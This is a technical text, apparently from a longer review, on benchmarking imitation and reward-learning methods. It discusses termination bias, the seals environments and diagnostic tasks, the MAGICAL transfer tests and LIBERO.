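| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant $\log 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The always-positive reward clearly fails, but the advantage of the neutral reward over $\log D$ is much less certain. Each rate comes from three seeds with 20 episodes each, so the differences on the last three tasks are two to seven episodes out of 60. The comparison with DAC is also slightly unfair to DAC, because Jena and colleagues used their own version, which trains the policy differently.

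AIRL already uses the neutral reward, and Kostrikov and colleagues had found a problem with it. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises an untrained learner, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. This hurts performance in tasks like Hopper, where the agent needs to survive. Since all five grid tasks reward finishing quickly, they would hardly reveal this problem. The neutral reward looks like a sensible default for goal-reaching tasks, but these results are weak evidence that it is unbiased in general.

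The constant-reward row matters most to benchmark designers. Without any demonstrations, an agent given a penalty of 0.69 per step solved Empty every time and DistShift about two thirds of the time. A better reward formula can't fix that, because the clue is in the environment.

### Giving every episode the same length

With a fixed horizon, the agent can't control how many steps of reward it collects. Suppose EarlyTerm− always ran for 10 steps, with a reward of 0 for each step spent in the third state. Leaving at once would still return −2, and staying would still return −10. But a learned reward of a constant $c$ in every state would now give both policies $10c$. To prefer leaving, the learner would have to learn from feedback that the third state is better than the other two.

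The best way to make every episode the same length is to let the simulation run on after a failure, so that a fallen robot lies on the ground and may try to get up. This isn't possible in tasks like MountainCar, where there is nothing left to simulate after the car reaches the top. For these, seals' *Utilities* include a wrapper that ignores the end signal and keeps returning a fixed observation. The reward for these extra steps is zero by default, which keeps the true return the same as in the original task. However, the frozen observation still shows that the event is important. The learner may again need only a single bit, whether being frozen is good or bad, but it now has to get that bit from the demonstrations or labels.

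In the Atari experiments, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the simulated teacher instead applied a penalty where an episode would have ended, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the labels. Pong was perhaps left out because a game of Pong ends whether the agent wins or loses.

The imitation library enforces the fixed horizon by default, raising an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP on episodes of varying length. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual steps and cannot exploit the length of an episode.

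Fixed horizons have two drawbacks. Training uses computation on robots that have already fallen, and the best action may depend on how much time is left. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, where the task itself ends, from truncation, where an outside time limit ends the episode. If the limit is part of the task, the observation should include the remaining time. Versions of Gym before 0.26 reported both events with a single signal, so older code may treat running out of time as if the robot had fallen.

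### What seals changes in the standard tasks

The renovated environments in seals include five locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Gleave and colleagues changed the Gym originals so that the observation always includes the robot's position and an episode no longer ends when the robot becomes "unhealthy". The second change affects only Hopper, Ant and Walker, since HalfCheetah and Swimmer never ended early.

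Hopper shows how much early termination can reveal about the task. In the original version, the episode ends as soon as the robot's height drops to 0.7 or its torso tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from upright. An agent that only tries to prolong the episode will therefore learn to stay almost upright, which is a large part of learning to hop. In the seals version, the agent has to learn this from the expert.

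GAIL still performs well when episodes no longer end early. Its normalised score, calculated from the returns that Gleave and colleagues report, is 1.01 on Hopper, 0.99 on Walker and 0.90 on Ant. GAIL's success on locomotion therefore does not come only from early endings, although these scores do not confirm any particular result from the original tasks. Returns from the two versions are not comparable, because a fall used to end the episode but can now leave the robot on the ground for hundreds of steps.

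Adding the position also has a drawback, because a cloned policy may then tie its actions to particular places on the track, which Gymnasium's default discourages. An experimenter could avoid this by giving the position to the reward model but not to the policy.

The *seals User Guide* lists the score in Atari games among the clues that the renovated environments remove, but most of the Atari environments still show it, according to a copy of the project's README at ecosyste.ms. HumanCompatibleAI reports in its release notes that version 0.2 added score masking to seven games. For other games or older versions, it is safest to assume that the score is visible.

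### The objection that real tasks do end

Jena and colleagues argue that tasks with several possible endings, some good and some bad, deserve more attention. They give the example of a robot that breaks the glass it was supposed to fetch and so cannot continue the task. They also point out that a researcher may be unable to modify an environment, particularly a physical one. A benchmark whose tasks never end could seem to avoid a problem that real systems must solve.

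A fixed horizon still allows irreversible failure. A broken glass can stay broken for the rest of the episode, and the agent then has to learn from feedback that this is bad. If anything, this is more realistic, since the world does not stop when a glass breaks. A variable horizon instead ends the stream of rewards, and the effect on the agent depends on the sign of the reward formula.

The objection is stronger when an episode's ending reveals only a small part of the goal. The imitation documentation gives the example of a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube, in episodes that end if it falls over. Knowing that it should stay upright hardly helps it solve the cube, so the documentation allows a variable horizon here if researchers disclose it prominently. It also allows one for studying the bias itself and for checking that code runs.

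Fixed horizons are not much help on physical robots, because someone may have to stop an attempt before the robot damages itself. A benchmark could reasonably treat each stop as human feedback, count it in the feedback budget and make it available to every method in the comparison.

### A checklist for auditing an environment

1. Run a random policy and the expert for 100 episodes each and compare the lengths. If they vary, list every rule that can end an episode and note whether it signals success, failure or a time limit.
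2. Train one agent with a reward of +1 at every step and another with −1. If either does much better than a random policy, its score shows how much the leak is worth. Publish that score next to the results.
3. Look at the images that the learner receives, after any cropping and resizing. Mask scores, life counters and other gauges, and check that the mask works in the installed version.
4. Check what else reaches the learner, such as signals for lost lives, extra information returned at each step, or a reward column in stored data.
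5. For each term of the ground-truth reward, find the entries of the observation from which a program could calculate it. Then train a model to predict the true reward from observations and actions, using plenty of data. If it fails, a reward learner with far less information will probably fail too.
6. Make every episode the same length, preferably by letting the simulation continue. If it has to freeze or reset, check that the ground-truth reward still ranks a few known good and bad policies correctly.
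7. Find out whether the training code treats the time limit as termination or truncation, and whether the agent needs to observe the time remaining.
8. Run each adversarial or preference-based method on both EarlyTerm tasks. Passing only one suggests a termination bias, and large differences between seeds suggest that the learned reward is arbitrary.
9. If a variable horizon is unavoidable, state the rules that end an episode, the formula that turns $D$ into a reward, and the value that the code assigns to the end of an episode.

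## Testing one ability at a time with small diagnostic tasks

Freire and colleagues created a suite of ten small tasks, each meant to test one ability or reveal one fault. Two of them, the EarlyTerm tasks, used only three states and exposed opposite biases in different versions of GAIL. The other eight cover problems such as irrelevant inputs, rare rewards and unfamiliar starting points.

Freire and colleagues compare these tasks to unit tests in software. A unit test for an online shop might check that one function adds sales tax correctly, while an end-to-end test would place a whole order. The end-to-end test is more realistic but slow, and a failure could come from anywhere in the shop's code. The cause of a poor score on a simulated robot task is similarly hard to find.

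Diagnostic tasks differ from unit tests in two ways. A unit test runs one function, whereas a diagnostic task runs the whole algorithm, including the reward model and the policy training, in a tiny environment, so a failure points to a missing ability but not to a faulty line of code. Training is also random, so one successful run is weak evidence that a method works. If a method fails in a fifth of its runs, an experiment with three seeds will miss the fault about half the time, and one with 15 seeds will miss it only about 4% of the time. Running 15 seeds is practical because the tasks are small.

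Small diagnostic tasks also make it easy to find out what a perfect agent would do. Anand, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* that bad behaviour may come from a flaw in the agent or from a task that even an ideal agent could not complete. Knowing the optimal policy rules out the second explanation, at least for an agent that knows the reward.

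### The eight tasks and the experiment

| Task | State | Actions | Steps | Reward | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | One of four numbered states | Two | 5 | 1 in state 2, −100 in state 3, otherwise 0 | Treating luck as something the agent controls |
| NoisyObs | Square on a 5×5 grid; the observation adds 20 random numbers | Four moves or stay | 15 | 1 on the centre square | Overfitting to irrelevant inputs |
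| Branching | One of 21 numbered states | Two | 10 | 1 in state 20 | Too little exploration |
| Parabola | Position x, y and the three coefficients of a curve | Any number, added to y | 20 | Minus the squared vertical distance from the curve | Poor control with continuous actions |
| LargestSum | 50 random numbers from 0 to 1 | Two | 1 | 1 for picking the half with the larger sum | Failure to scale to many inputs |
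| InitShift | One of seven states in a branching tree | Two | 2 | +1, −1, −1 and +2 at the four end points | Reliance on demonstrations from another starting point |
| ProcGoal | Grid positions of the agent and its goal | Four moves or stay | 30 | Minus the number of moves to the goal | Memorising instead of generalising |
| Sort | Four random numbers | Swap any two | 8 | Change in the number of correctly placed items, plus 1 at each step that leaves the list sorted | Failure to learn comparisons |

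The paper's main text and appendix disagree on four of these tasks. In the appendix's version of RiskyPath, the gamble leads to state 1 or state 2, so the agent could never reach the disastrous state 3. Gambling would never be worse than playing safe, which defeats the purpose of the task. The appendix also omits the minus sign from Parabola's reward, so an agent could earn unlimited reward by moving away from the curve. The table follows the main text, which is almost certainly right about both RiskyPath and Parabola.

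The other two disagreements are less serious. LargestSum's two action labels are swapped, which is harmless if the expert and the reward use the same convention. In NoisyObs, the agent starts at a random corner according to the main text but always at the same corner according to the appendix. With a fixed start, the demonstrations may cover only five of the 25 squares.

The *Diagnostic Tasks* page of the seals documentation lists the names of the released environments, such as seals/RiskyPath-v0, but not their rules. So before relying on a result, a user should check the installed version by printing RiskyPath's transition probabilities and the reward for one step of Parabola.

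Freire and colleagues tested BC, GAIL, AIRL, DRLHP and two older forms of IRL, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward as a baseline. They ran each method with 15 seeds and 500,000 steps per run, and left most hyperparameters at their defaults. Counting variants, there were 12 algorithms and ten tasks, which made up to 1,800 runs, although some algorithms could not run on every task. The same number of runs on simulated robots, at two hours each, would occupy one GPU for 150 days.

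The imitation methods got as many steps of optimal demonstrations as they had steps of training, and DRLHP got error-free labels computed from the true reward. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these methods learn from a few demonstrations or from careless raters. They also date from 2020, and some of the implementations have changed since.

### RiskyPath: when a model mistakes luck for skill

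In RiskyPath, the agent starts in state 0. The safe action leads to state 1, from which another action leads to the goal, state 2. The risky action leads straight to the goal half the time and to state 3 the other half. The agent can't leave either state 2 or state 3. Counting the reward for the state that each of the five actions leads to, the possible returns are

$$\text{safe: } 0+1+1+1+1 = 4, \qquad \text{lucky: } 5, \qquad \text{unlucky: } -500.$$

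The gamble has an expected return of $(5-500)/2 = -247.5$, so any sensible agent plays safe.

Maximum entropy IRL, an early method that many later ones build on, weights each trajectory $\tau$ by $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its return. The lucky path gets a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, the safe path $e^4 \approx 55$, and the unlucky path $e^{-500}$, which is effectively zero. Under this formula, an expert who knows the true reward should take the lucky path 2.7 times as often as the safe one and almost never take the unlucky one. But the expert cannot choose between the lucky and unlucky paths as the formula assumes, because they are two outcomes of the same action, the gamble.

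When this model has to explain an expert who always plays safe, no reward for the states fits well. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the learned rewards for states 1 and 2. The safe path is more likely than the lucky one only if

$$r_1 + 4r_2 > 5r_2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_1 > r_2.$$

But if state 1 is worth more than the goal, staying in state 1 for all five steps is even more likely. Fu and colleagues' version of the formula also multiplies each weight by the probability of the transitions, but this helps only a little. It halves the weight of the lucky path, so the expert's path can be the most likely one if $r_2$ exceeds $r_1$ by less than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas the true difference is 1.

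Maximum causal entropy IRL corrects this by averaging over the outcomes of an action before taking the exponential. If we ignore the method's small bonus for randomness, the gamble gets a weight of about $e^{-247.5}$, compared with $e^4$ for the safe choice. In the experiment, maximum entropy IRL did poorly on RiskyPath and the causal version did well, as the theory predicts. The other methods avoided the problem because they work with one state and action at a time instead of whole trajectories.

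RiskyPath covers only one kind of randomness, so a method that passes it could still fail under other kinds of uncertainty. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for ordinary reinforcement learning, also covers corrupted actions, random events, rules that drift over time and missing information. The two agents it tests, DreamerV3 and STORM, perform worse under such uncertainty.

### Branching: when the learner never sees the goal

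In Branching, the agent faces up to ten choices in a row. A right choice moves it forward two states, and a wrong one puts it in a dead end for the rest of the episode. A random policy reaches the goal with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}024}.$$

The first demonstration gives an imitation learner the whole route to the goal, whereas DRLHP learns only from comparisons between episodes of its own policy. If both episodes fail, the comparison is a tie. A comparison is informative only if exactly one of the two episodes reaches the goal, which happens in about one in 512 comparisons of random episodes. With 1,000 comparisons, the learner would get about two informative labels on average, and about one time in seven it would get none.

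DRLHP scored lower on Branching than the methods that learn from demonstrations, and some of its runs never consistently found the goal. The training budget doesn't fully explain this, because a policy that stayed random would reach the goal about 49 times in the 50,000 episodes that make up 500,000 steps. But DRLHP trains its policy on a learned reward that starts out arbitrary, which may steer the agent into dead ends before it has produced a useful comparison. Freire and colleagues add that the agent has to find the goal several times before the learned reward changes much.

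According to the formula in the appendix, the same action is right at every fork, so an agent that happens to settle on that action everywhere will reach the goal without exploring. A stricter version of the task would vary the right action from fork to fork. ecosyste.ms lists seals under the MIT licence, so anyone may publish such a variant.

### Where behavioural cloning succeeds and where it fails

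BC tended to score either close to the expert or close to random, with little difference between seeds. It was near-optimal on NoisyObs and matched the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal. On Parabola and Sort it did about as well as random actions.

Its success on LargestSum required combining many weak clues, since a rule that looks at only one of the 50 numbers would be right about 55% of the time. Most other methods fell short of the expert on this task. Some could not have succeeded, because they learned a reward that depends only on the state, while the true reward depends on which action the agent picks.

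ProcGoal has 20,201 possible starting squares and 40 possible goals for each, which gives about 808,000 combinations. A run of 500,000 steps contains fewer than 17,000 episodes, so the learner sees at most about 2% of the combinations. However, the same simple rule applies to all of them, which is to subtract the agent's position from the goal's and move to reduce the difference. Most of the other methods got reasonable scores, but their scores varied a lot between seeds.

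Freire and colleagues suggest that BC fails on Parabola because it generalises less well than methods that learn a reward, which tend towards goal-directed behaviour. This is plausible in principle, because a cloned policy's errors accumulate. If the policy errs by $e$ in the same direction at every step, its total squared error is

$$e^2(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 20^2) = 2{,}870\,e^2.$$

But the numbers don't fit this explanation well. The curve never requires a move larger than about 0.15. Even a clone that errs by 0.1 every time would accumulate a squared error of only 28.7. If the random policy's moves have a typical size of 1, its total squared error averages about 210, and the clone would score 0.86. To score near zero, the clone would have to make errors almost as large as random moves, despite having 25,000 demonstrated curves to learn from. That looks more like a problem with the implementation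 or its default settings, for instance if the program adds exploration noise to the cloned actions during testing.

Results on Sort are harder to interpret because even reinforcement learning on the true reward did not reach expert level with every seed. A low score may therefore come from difficulty in training the policy rather than from a poor learned reward. Apart from this baseline, the best method was a version of DRLHP whose reward depended only on the state. The true reward also includes a term for how many more items are in place than before, but leaving it out does not change the best behaviour because it has the form $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

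No imitator can pass InitShift except by luck. The expert starts at the root of the tree and takes action 1 twice to reach the best end point, worth +2. The learner starts one step down the other branch, where action 0 earns +1 and action 1 earns −1. A clone that repeats action 1 therefore gets a normalised score of −1. Methods that inferred a reward for state-action pairs from demonstrations also did worse than random, because they had learned that action 1 is good. Methods that inferred a reward for states alone came closer to random.

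DRLHP passes easily because it compares episodes that the learner generates from the new starting point. InitShift is useful for showing what kind of feedback a problem needs, but it is a poor way to rank imitation methods. If an imitator passes with nearly every seed, the experimenter should look for a leak. A common mistake would be to record the demonstrations in InitShiftTest, which seals registers for the learner, instead of InitShiftTrain, which it registers for the expert.

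### The same algorithm in different code

Implementations of the same algorithm also differed in ways other than termination bias. GAIL from Stable Baselines did worse than GAIL from the imitation library on every task, and much worse than Justin Fu's version on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. AIRL from the imitation library came close to the expert on Parabola, while Fu's AIRL did worse than random. But Fu's AIRL beat the main imitation-library version on ProcGoal, so neither AIRL implementation was better on every task.

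Each library has its own default settings, which Freire and colleagues did not tune, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the settings. Some of the gaps might close with a different learning rate. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to claim that a new method beats GAIL, though hardly at all to someone who downloads a baseline and runs it unchanged.

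### Repairing DRLHP with the same tasks

An attempt to fix DRLHP best illustrates how to use the suite. DRLHP's average scores were reasonable, but it matched the expert on some seeds and hardly beat random play on others. Freire and colleagues suspected that the episodes it compared were too similar.

They attribute this to a feedback loop. Suppose that halfway through training the agent reaches a very good state for the first time. The reward model has no data on this state, so its prediction there is arbitrary and probably lower than for a fairly good state it has been trained on. Training then teaches the policy to avoid the new state. Since DRLHP draws its comparisons from the policy's behavior, the state never appears in a comparison, and the reward model's prediction is never corrected.

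An experiment on NoisyObs gave some support to this idea. Freire and colleagues varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500 on a seven-by-seven grid, with 24 seeds and 3 million steps per run. The average return was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5, even though more noise would be expected to make the task harder. With 5, the results varied widely between seeds, and with 500 even the best runs were poor. Moderate noise may stop the policy from settling too early, so that it continues to visit varied squares, while heavy noise may hide the reward.

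They then tried three small changes, each meant to make the comparisons more varied:

- **Slower policy learning.** A lower learning rate keeps the policy close to random for longer.
- **Epsilon-greedy queries.** When the program collects episodes for comparison, it replaces the policy's action with a random one 10% of the time.
- **An exploration bonus.** The agent earns extra reward for unfamiliar states and actions. To measure familiarity, the program trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is large on inputs that the first network has rarely seen. This network trains only on episodes that the program has submitted for comparison, so a state can still earn a bonus if the agent has visited it often but no label covers it.

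All three changes raised scores on Branching, although slower learning helped only modestly. Epsilon-greedy queries and the bonus also clearly raised scores on LargestSum. The bonus did badly on Parabola and ProcGoal, perhaps because these tasks have so many states that the agent kept exploring instead of pursuing the goal. Epsilon-greedy queries were the safest choice, scoring about as well as or better than the original on every task.

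Random actions help on LargestSum because they make more comparisons informative. A comparison between two single decisions is informative only if one is right and the other wrong. If the policy is right 99% of the time, about 2% of comparisons are informative. If it takes a random action 10% of the time, and half of those actions are right by chance, then 94% of the decisions shown are right and about 11% of comparisons are informative.

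On Branching, how much epsilon-greedy queries help depends on how close the policy already is to the correct path. With two actions, a 10% chance of acting at random means a 5% chance of switching to the other action. If a settled policy makes one wrong choice out of ten, an episode reaches the goal with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 1 in 32. With two wrong choices the chance falls to about 1 in 600, and with three to about 1 in 11,500, which is far worse than acting entirely at random. Epsilon-greedy queries can therefore correct a policy that is nearly right, but not one that has settled on the wrong route early. A longer path would probably need the bonus or a different method.

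The sequence is worth copying. Large differences between seeds suggested a fault, the noise experiment made one explanation more likely, and each repair changed one thing. Because each task isolates one ability, the scores could show that the bonus improved exploration on Branching but caused too much of it on ProcGoal. On a simulated robot, the two effects might have cancelled out, and the unchanged score would not have revealed either one.

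Freire and colleagues judged the repair on the same tasks that had revealed the fault, which is the study's weakness. They did not try the modified versions on a larger environment, so epsilon-greedy queries are promising but not yet an established improvement. It is also unclear how people would judge episodes containing random actions, since the labels came from the true reward.

### Do small tasks predict results on large ones?

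Freire and colleagues hope that a method that passes a broad enough set of diagnostic tasks will also do well on general ones. Their experiments don't test this, because they ran the methods only on the small tasks. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) claim less for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a suite of small tests for unsafe behaviour. They treat such tests as minimal checks, because an agent that fails in a simple grid is unlikely to do better in the real world, but passing proves little about how it would behave there.

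Termination bias is the best evidence that diagnostic tasks can predict failures elsewhere. An always-positive reward leads GAIL to prolong episodes in EarlyTerm−, where the agent should finish quickly. The same reward made GAIL fail on Kostrikov and colleagues' simulated robot arm task, where the agent should also finish quickly.

Other failures are less reliable predictors of performance on larger tasks. BC scored near random on Parabola, yet Kostrikov and colleagues found it competitive with GAIL on simulated robots, which also need continuous control. If BC failed on Parabola because of the default settings, even the modest argument needs a qualification, because the settings, rather than the method, may be at fault when a test is failed. DRLHP struggled on Branching, but in robotics tasks the agents of Christiano and colleagues slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward.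 Those tasks reward progress at almost every step, so the learner doesn't have to find a rare success. A failure on a diagnostic task seems to predict trouble on a larger task only when both depend on the same ability.

A method that passes every diagnostic task may still fail on a realistic one, because each diagnostic task presents only one difficulty. A robot learning to stack blocks faces rare rewards, irrelevant inputs and uncertain outcomes together. A method might handle ten forks in a row in one task and ignore 20 random inputs in another, but fail when the forks come with random inputs. Even the effects of a single difficulty can be hard to extrapolate. In the noise experiment, going from 5 random inputs to 50 improved the average.

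Freire and colleagues cite bsuite, the Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (2020), as an earlier success for this approach. It tests ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the true reward. If bsuite scores closely matched results on large tasks, that would support using small tasks to check how well a policy trains on a given reward, but it would not show that small tasks can detect a badly learned reward.

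The correlation between a dozen methods' rankings on the two kinds of task could be misleading. An implementation that is bad in general, as Stable Baselines' GAIL seems to have been, would rank low on both and raise the correlation without showing that any particular test had predicted anything.

Planting known faults in a working method would be more informative. A researcher could reverse the termination bias, reduce exploration or add irrelevant inputs, and record which diagnostic tasks each change affects. The researcher would then write down how each altered version should perform on larger tasks before running it on them. For example, reduced exploration should hurt performance in a maze with one distant goal but make little difference in a running task that gives reward at every step.

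Medium-sized tasks could show where a prediction breaks down. For RiskyPath, a natural choice is the slippery version of CliffWalking, which EnvPool's *toy text* describes. The agent crosses a board of 4 by 12 squares, losing 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff along the bottom edge. Each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise to one side or the other, so every step along the edge risks a fall. If maximum entropy IRL fails here too and the causal version does not, the result from RiskyPath will have held beyond its own four states. Episodes end when the agent reaches the goal, so the experimenter would first have to make them all the same length.

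## Testing imitation in situations that differ from the demonstrations

Most imitation benchmarks test a policy in the setting of its demonstrations, which rewards copying. If the simulation is deterministic and the test starts exactly where the recording did, a program that replays the recorded key presses without using its camera gets a perfect score. Such a test gives little evidence of whether a policy would reach the same goal if the furniture were moved.

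Some earlier researchers dealt with this by making their own changes to standard tasks. Fu and colleagues, for example, learned a reward from demonstrations on the four-legged Ant and tested it on an Ant with two legs disabled. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) object that such changes are ad hoc and that the goal is usually just to run forward. Their suite uses different settings for the tests than for the demonstrations, and changes one thing at a time.

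### MAGICAL's world and tasks

MAGICAL is set in a square workspace, two units wide, seen from above. A robot with a gripper drives around pushing blocks of four shapes (square, pentagon, star and circle) and four colours. Coloured rectangles on the floor are goal regions, which the robot can drive over but not move. At each step the robot can go forward, go backward or stop; turn left, turn right or keep straight; and close its gripper or let it open. These choices combine into 18 actions, few enough for a person to record demonstrations on a keyboard. The learner receives the last four images, which cover about half a second. By default the view is egocentric, so the robot always appears at the same spot and the world turns around it.

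| Task | Goal | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block to the opposite corner | 80 | Falls from 1 to 0 with distance from the corner |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 40 | 1 or 0 |
| MatchRegions | Push every block of the region's colour, and no other, into the region | 120 | Share of the right blocks inside, reduced for wrong ones |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 180 | 1, or 0.5 if one block is out of line, otherwise 0 |
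| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in | 100 | 1, reduced for wrong blocks; 0 if the copy or the original is outside |
| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 60 | 1 or 0 |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 320 | 0 up to half the blocks correct, then rising to 1 |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 320 | As for ClusterColour |

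The scoring function takes a whole trajectory and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is the score of a robot that does nothing and 1 is the score of a perfect demonstrator. The usual normalised score instead sets 0 at the performance of a random policy. A trajectory score doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps, so it can express goals such as "leave the other blocks where they were". In practice, all eight scores depend on the final state, in some tasks compared with the first one, so a robot that scatters the blocks and then tidies them up still scores 1.

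In MatchRegions, let $T$ be the set of blocks that belong in the region, $D$ the others, and $R$ the blocks that are inside at the end. The score is

$$S = \frac{|T \cap R|}{|T|} \times \left(1 - \frac{|D \cap R|}{|R|}\right).$$

If three blocks belong in the region and the robot pushes in two of them plus one wrong block, it scores $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{3}) \approx 0.44$.

All variants of a task share the same fixed horizon.

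### One task in seven variants

Every demonstration of a task starts from the same state. The learner is then tested on up to seven variants of the task for which it has no demonstrations. The table describes these variants for MatchRegions and gives the average scores that Toyer and colleagues report for behavioural cloning and GAIL.

| Variant | What changes | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (demonstration setting) | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.94 |
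| Jitter | Robot and objects shift and turn by up to 5% of the possible range | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Layout | Robot and blocks start anywhere; the region's place and size change | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Colour | Colours, and so which blocks belong in the region | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Shape | Block shapes, which the robot should ignore | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| CountPlus | Number of blocks, with their shapes, colours and positions | 0.07 | 0.14 |
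| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| All | Everything above that applies | 0.05 | 0.14 |

GAIL may score 0.93 under Shape because it has learned that shape doesn't matter, or because it drives a memorised route past the places where the right blocks were in the demonstrations. That route would also score well, since new shapes don't move anything. The other rows fit the second explanation better, because performance holds up whenever the old route still works and collapses when the blocks move or different ones become the right ones. Testing on a single variant can't show whether a policy has learned what to ignore or barely uses its observations.

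### The 2020 results

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations per task themselves, using several strategies for each task, and every training run used 10 of them. They trained each method five times per task with different random seeds and tested each policy on 100 episodes of every variant. A GAIL run took about ten hours and a BC run about half an hour, and up to 16 runs shared a machine with four graphics cards. Repeating the GAIL experiment on all eight tasks would therefore take at least 25 hours on such a machine.

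| Method | Demonstration setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| BC, no image augmentation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| BC, fixed view | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| BC, trained on all tasks | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, no image augmentation | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
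| GAIL, fixed view | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, trained on all tasks | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With new layouts, BC's score falls from 0.64 to 0.14 and GAIL's from 0.72 to 0.22. The comparison is slightly uneven because MoveToCorner, one of the easiest tasks, has no Layout variant. Without it, the starting scores are 0.59 and 0.69, so the drops are nearly as large. A more serious problem is that neither method scores above 0.5 on MakeLine, ClusterColour or ClusterShape even in the demonstration setting, although the designers wanted existing algorithms to do at least that well. A low Layout score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about transfer.

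The clearest evidence comes from the tasks on which GAIL had scored almost perfectly. Its score falls from 0.94 to 0.21 on MatchRegions, from 0.98 to 0.10 on FindDupe and from 0.99 to 0.32 on FixColour. On FixColour, the robot often drives the same forward arc wherever it starts.

Both methods performed worse with new colours than with new shapes. Part of the gap arises because colour determines the right action in more of the tasks than shape does. But GAIL's score on ClusterShape, where colour is irrelevant, dropped from 0.44 to 0.02 when only the colours changed. On ClusterColour, where shape is irrelevant, new shapes lowered GAIL's score only from 0.12 to 0.08. Robots facing an unfamiliar colour sometimes froze or drove off in the wrong direction.

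Image augmentation means training on slightly altered copies of the images, which here were shifted by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees, varied slightly in colour and given added noise. For BC, nearly all the benefit came from the shifts and rotations, and augmentation helped mainly with changes similar to those it had introduced in training. The benefit was largest under Jitter, where the objects move by about as much as the augmented images do. Under Layout, augmentation raised BC's score only from 0.12 to 0.14.

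The choice of viewpoint affected which changes the policies could handle. On MoveToRegion, GAIL policies with the egocentric view learned to turn until the goal region was straight ahead and then drive, which works wherever the region is. They scored 0.71 under Layout but only 0.40 under Colour. With a fixed view of the whole workspace, the scores were 0.08 and 0.95. The fixed-view policy probably drove to a remembered place instead of looking for the region, so changing the region's colour had little effect.

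Training one network on all eight tasks was meant to teach the learner that objects come in many colours. It raised BC's score on FixColour from 0.62 to 0.76, but mostly left transfer unchanged or made it worse. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to tell which task it was doing. For GAIL, another possible explanation is too little training. The training settings were the same as for a single task, and the program split each batch among the tasks, so each task apparently got about an eighth of the training. GAIL's drop from 0.72 to 0.37 in the demonstration setting is consistent with this, so the drop is only weak evidence against multi-task training itself.

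### Why the pooled standard deviations are so large

BC's average of 0.64 in the demonstration setting comes with a standard deviation of 0.29, which makes the method look wildly erratic. On individual tasks, however, the standard deviation between seeds lies between 0.03 and 0.14. The pooled figure is large because the tasks differ in difficulty, with BC averaging 0.98 on MoveToCorner and 0.16 on ClusterColour. The variance of the pooled scores is the variance between the task averages plus the average variance within a task:

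$$\underbrace{0.075}_{\text{between tasks}} + \underbrace{0.008}_{\text{within tasks}} = 0.083, \qquad \sqrt{0.083} \approx 0.29.$$

About 90% of the variance thus comes from the choice of tasks and would remain even if all runs on the same task gave the same result. The sensible way to compare BC and GAIL is task by task, using runs of both methods on the same variant. Treating 0.29 as an error bar would wrongly suggest that the two methods are indistinguishable.

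### What robomimic and LIBERO test

The robot-arm suites robomimic and LIBERO are closer to real tasks such as handling crockery than pushing coloured blocks around a square is. The usual test in robomimic repeats the demonstrated task, so it measures how well an algorithm learns from human data but not whether that learning transfers to a new scene.

LIBERO's original purpose was to study transfer from earlier tasks to later ones, but it has become a standard test for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. VLA researchers generally report success on four groups of tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

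High scores in this second use mean less than they seem to. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. This is roughly MAGICAL's Jitter variant.

The success rates of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero once objects were moved more than 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5's success rate did not reach zero until about 0.4 units. On the Goal tasks with altered positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, so the paper's headline claim that performance collapses to 0.0% does not hold for every model. Policies could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when given both in one instruction.

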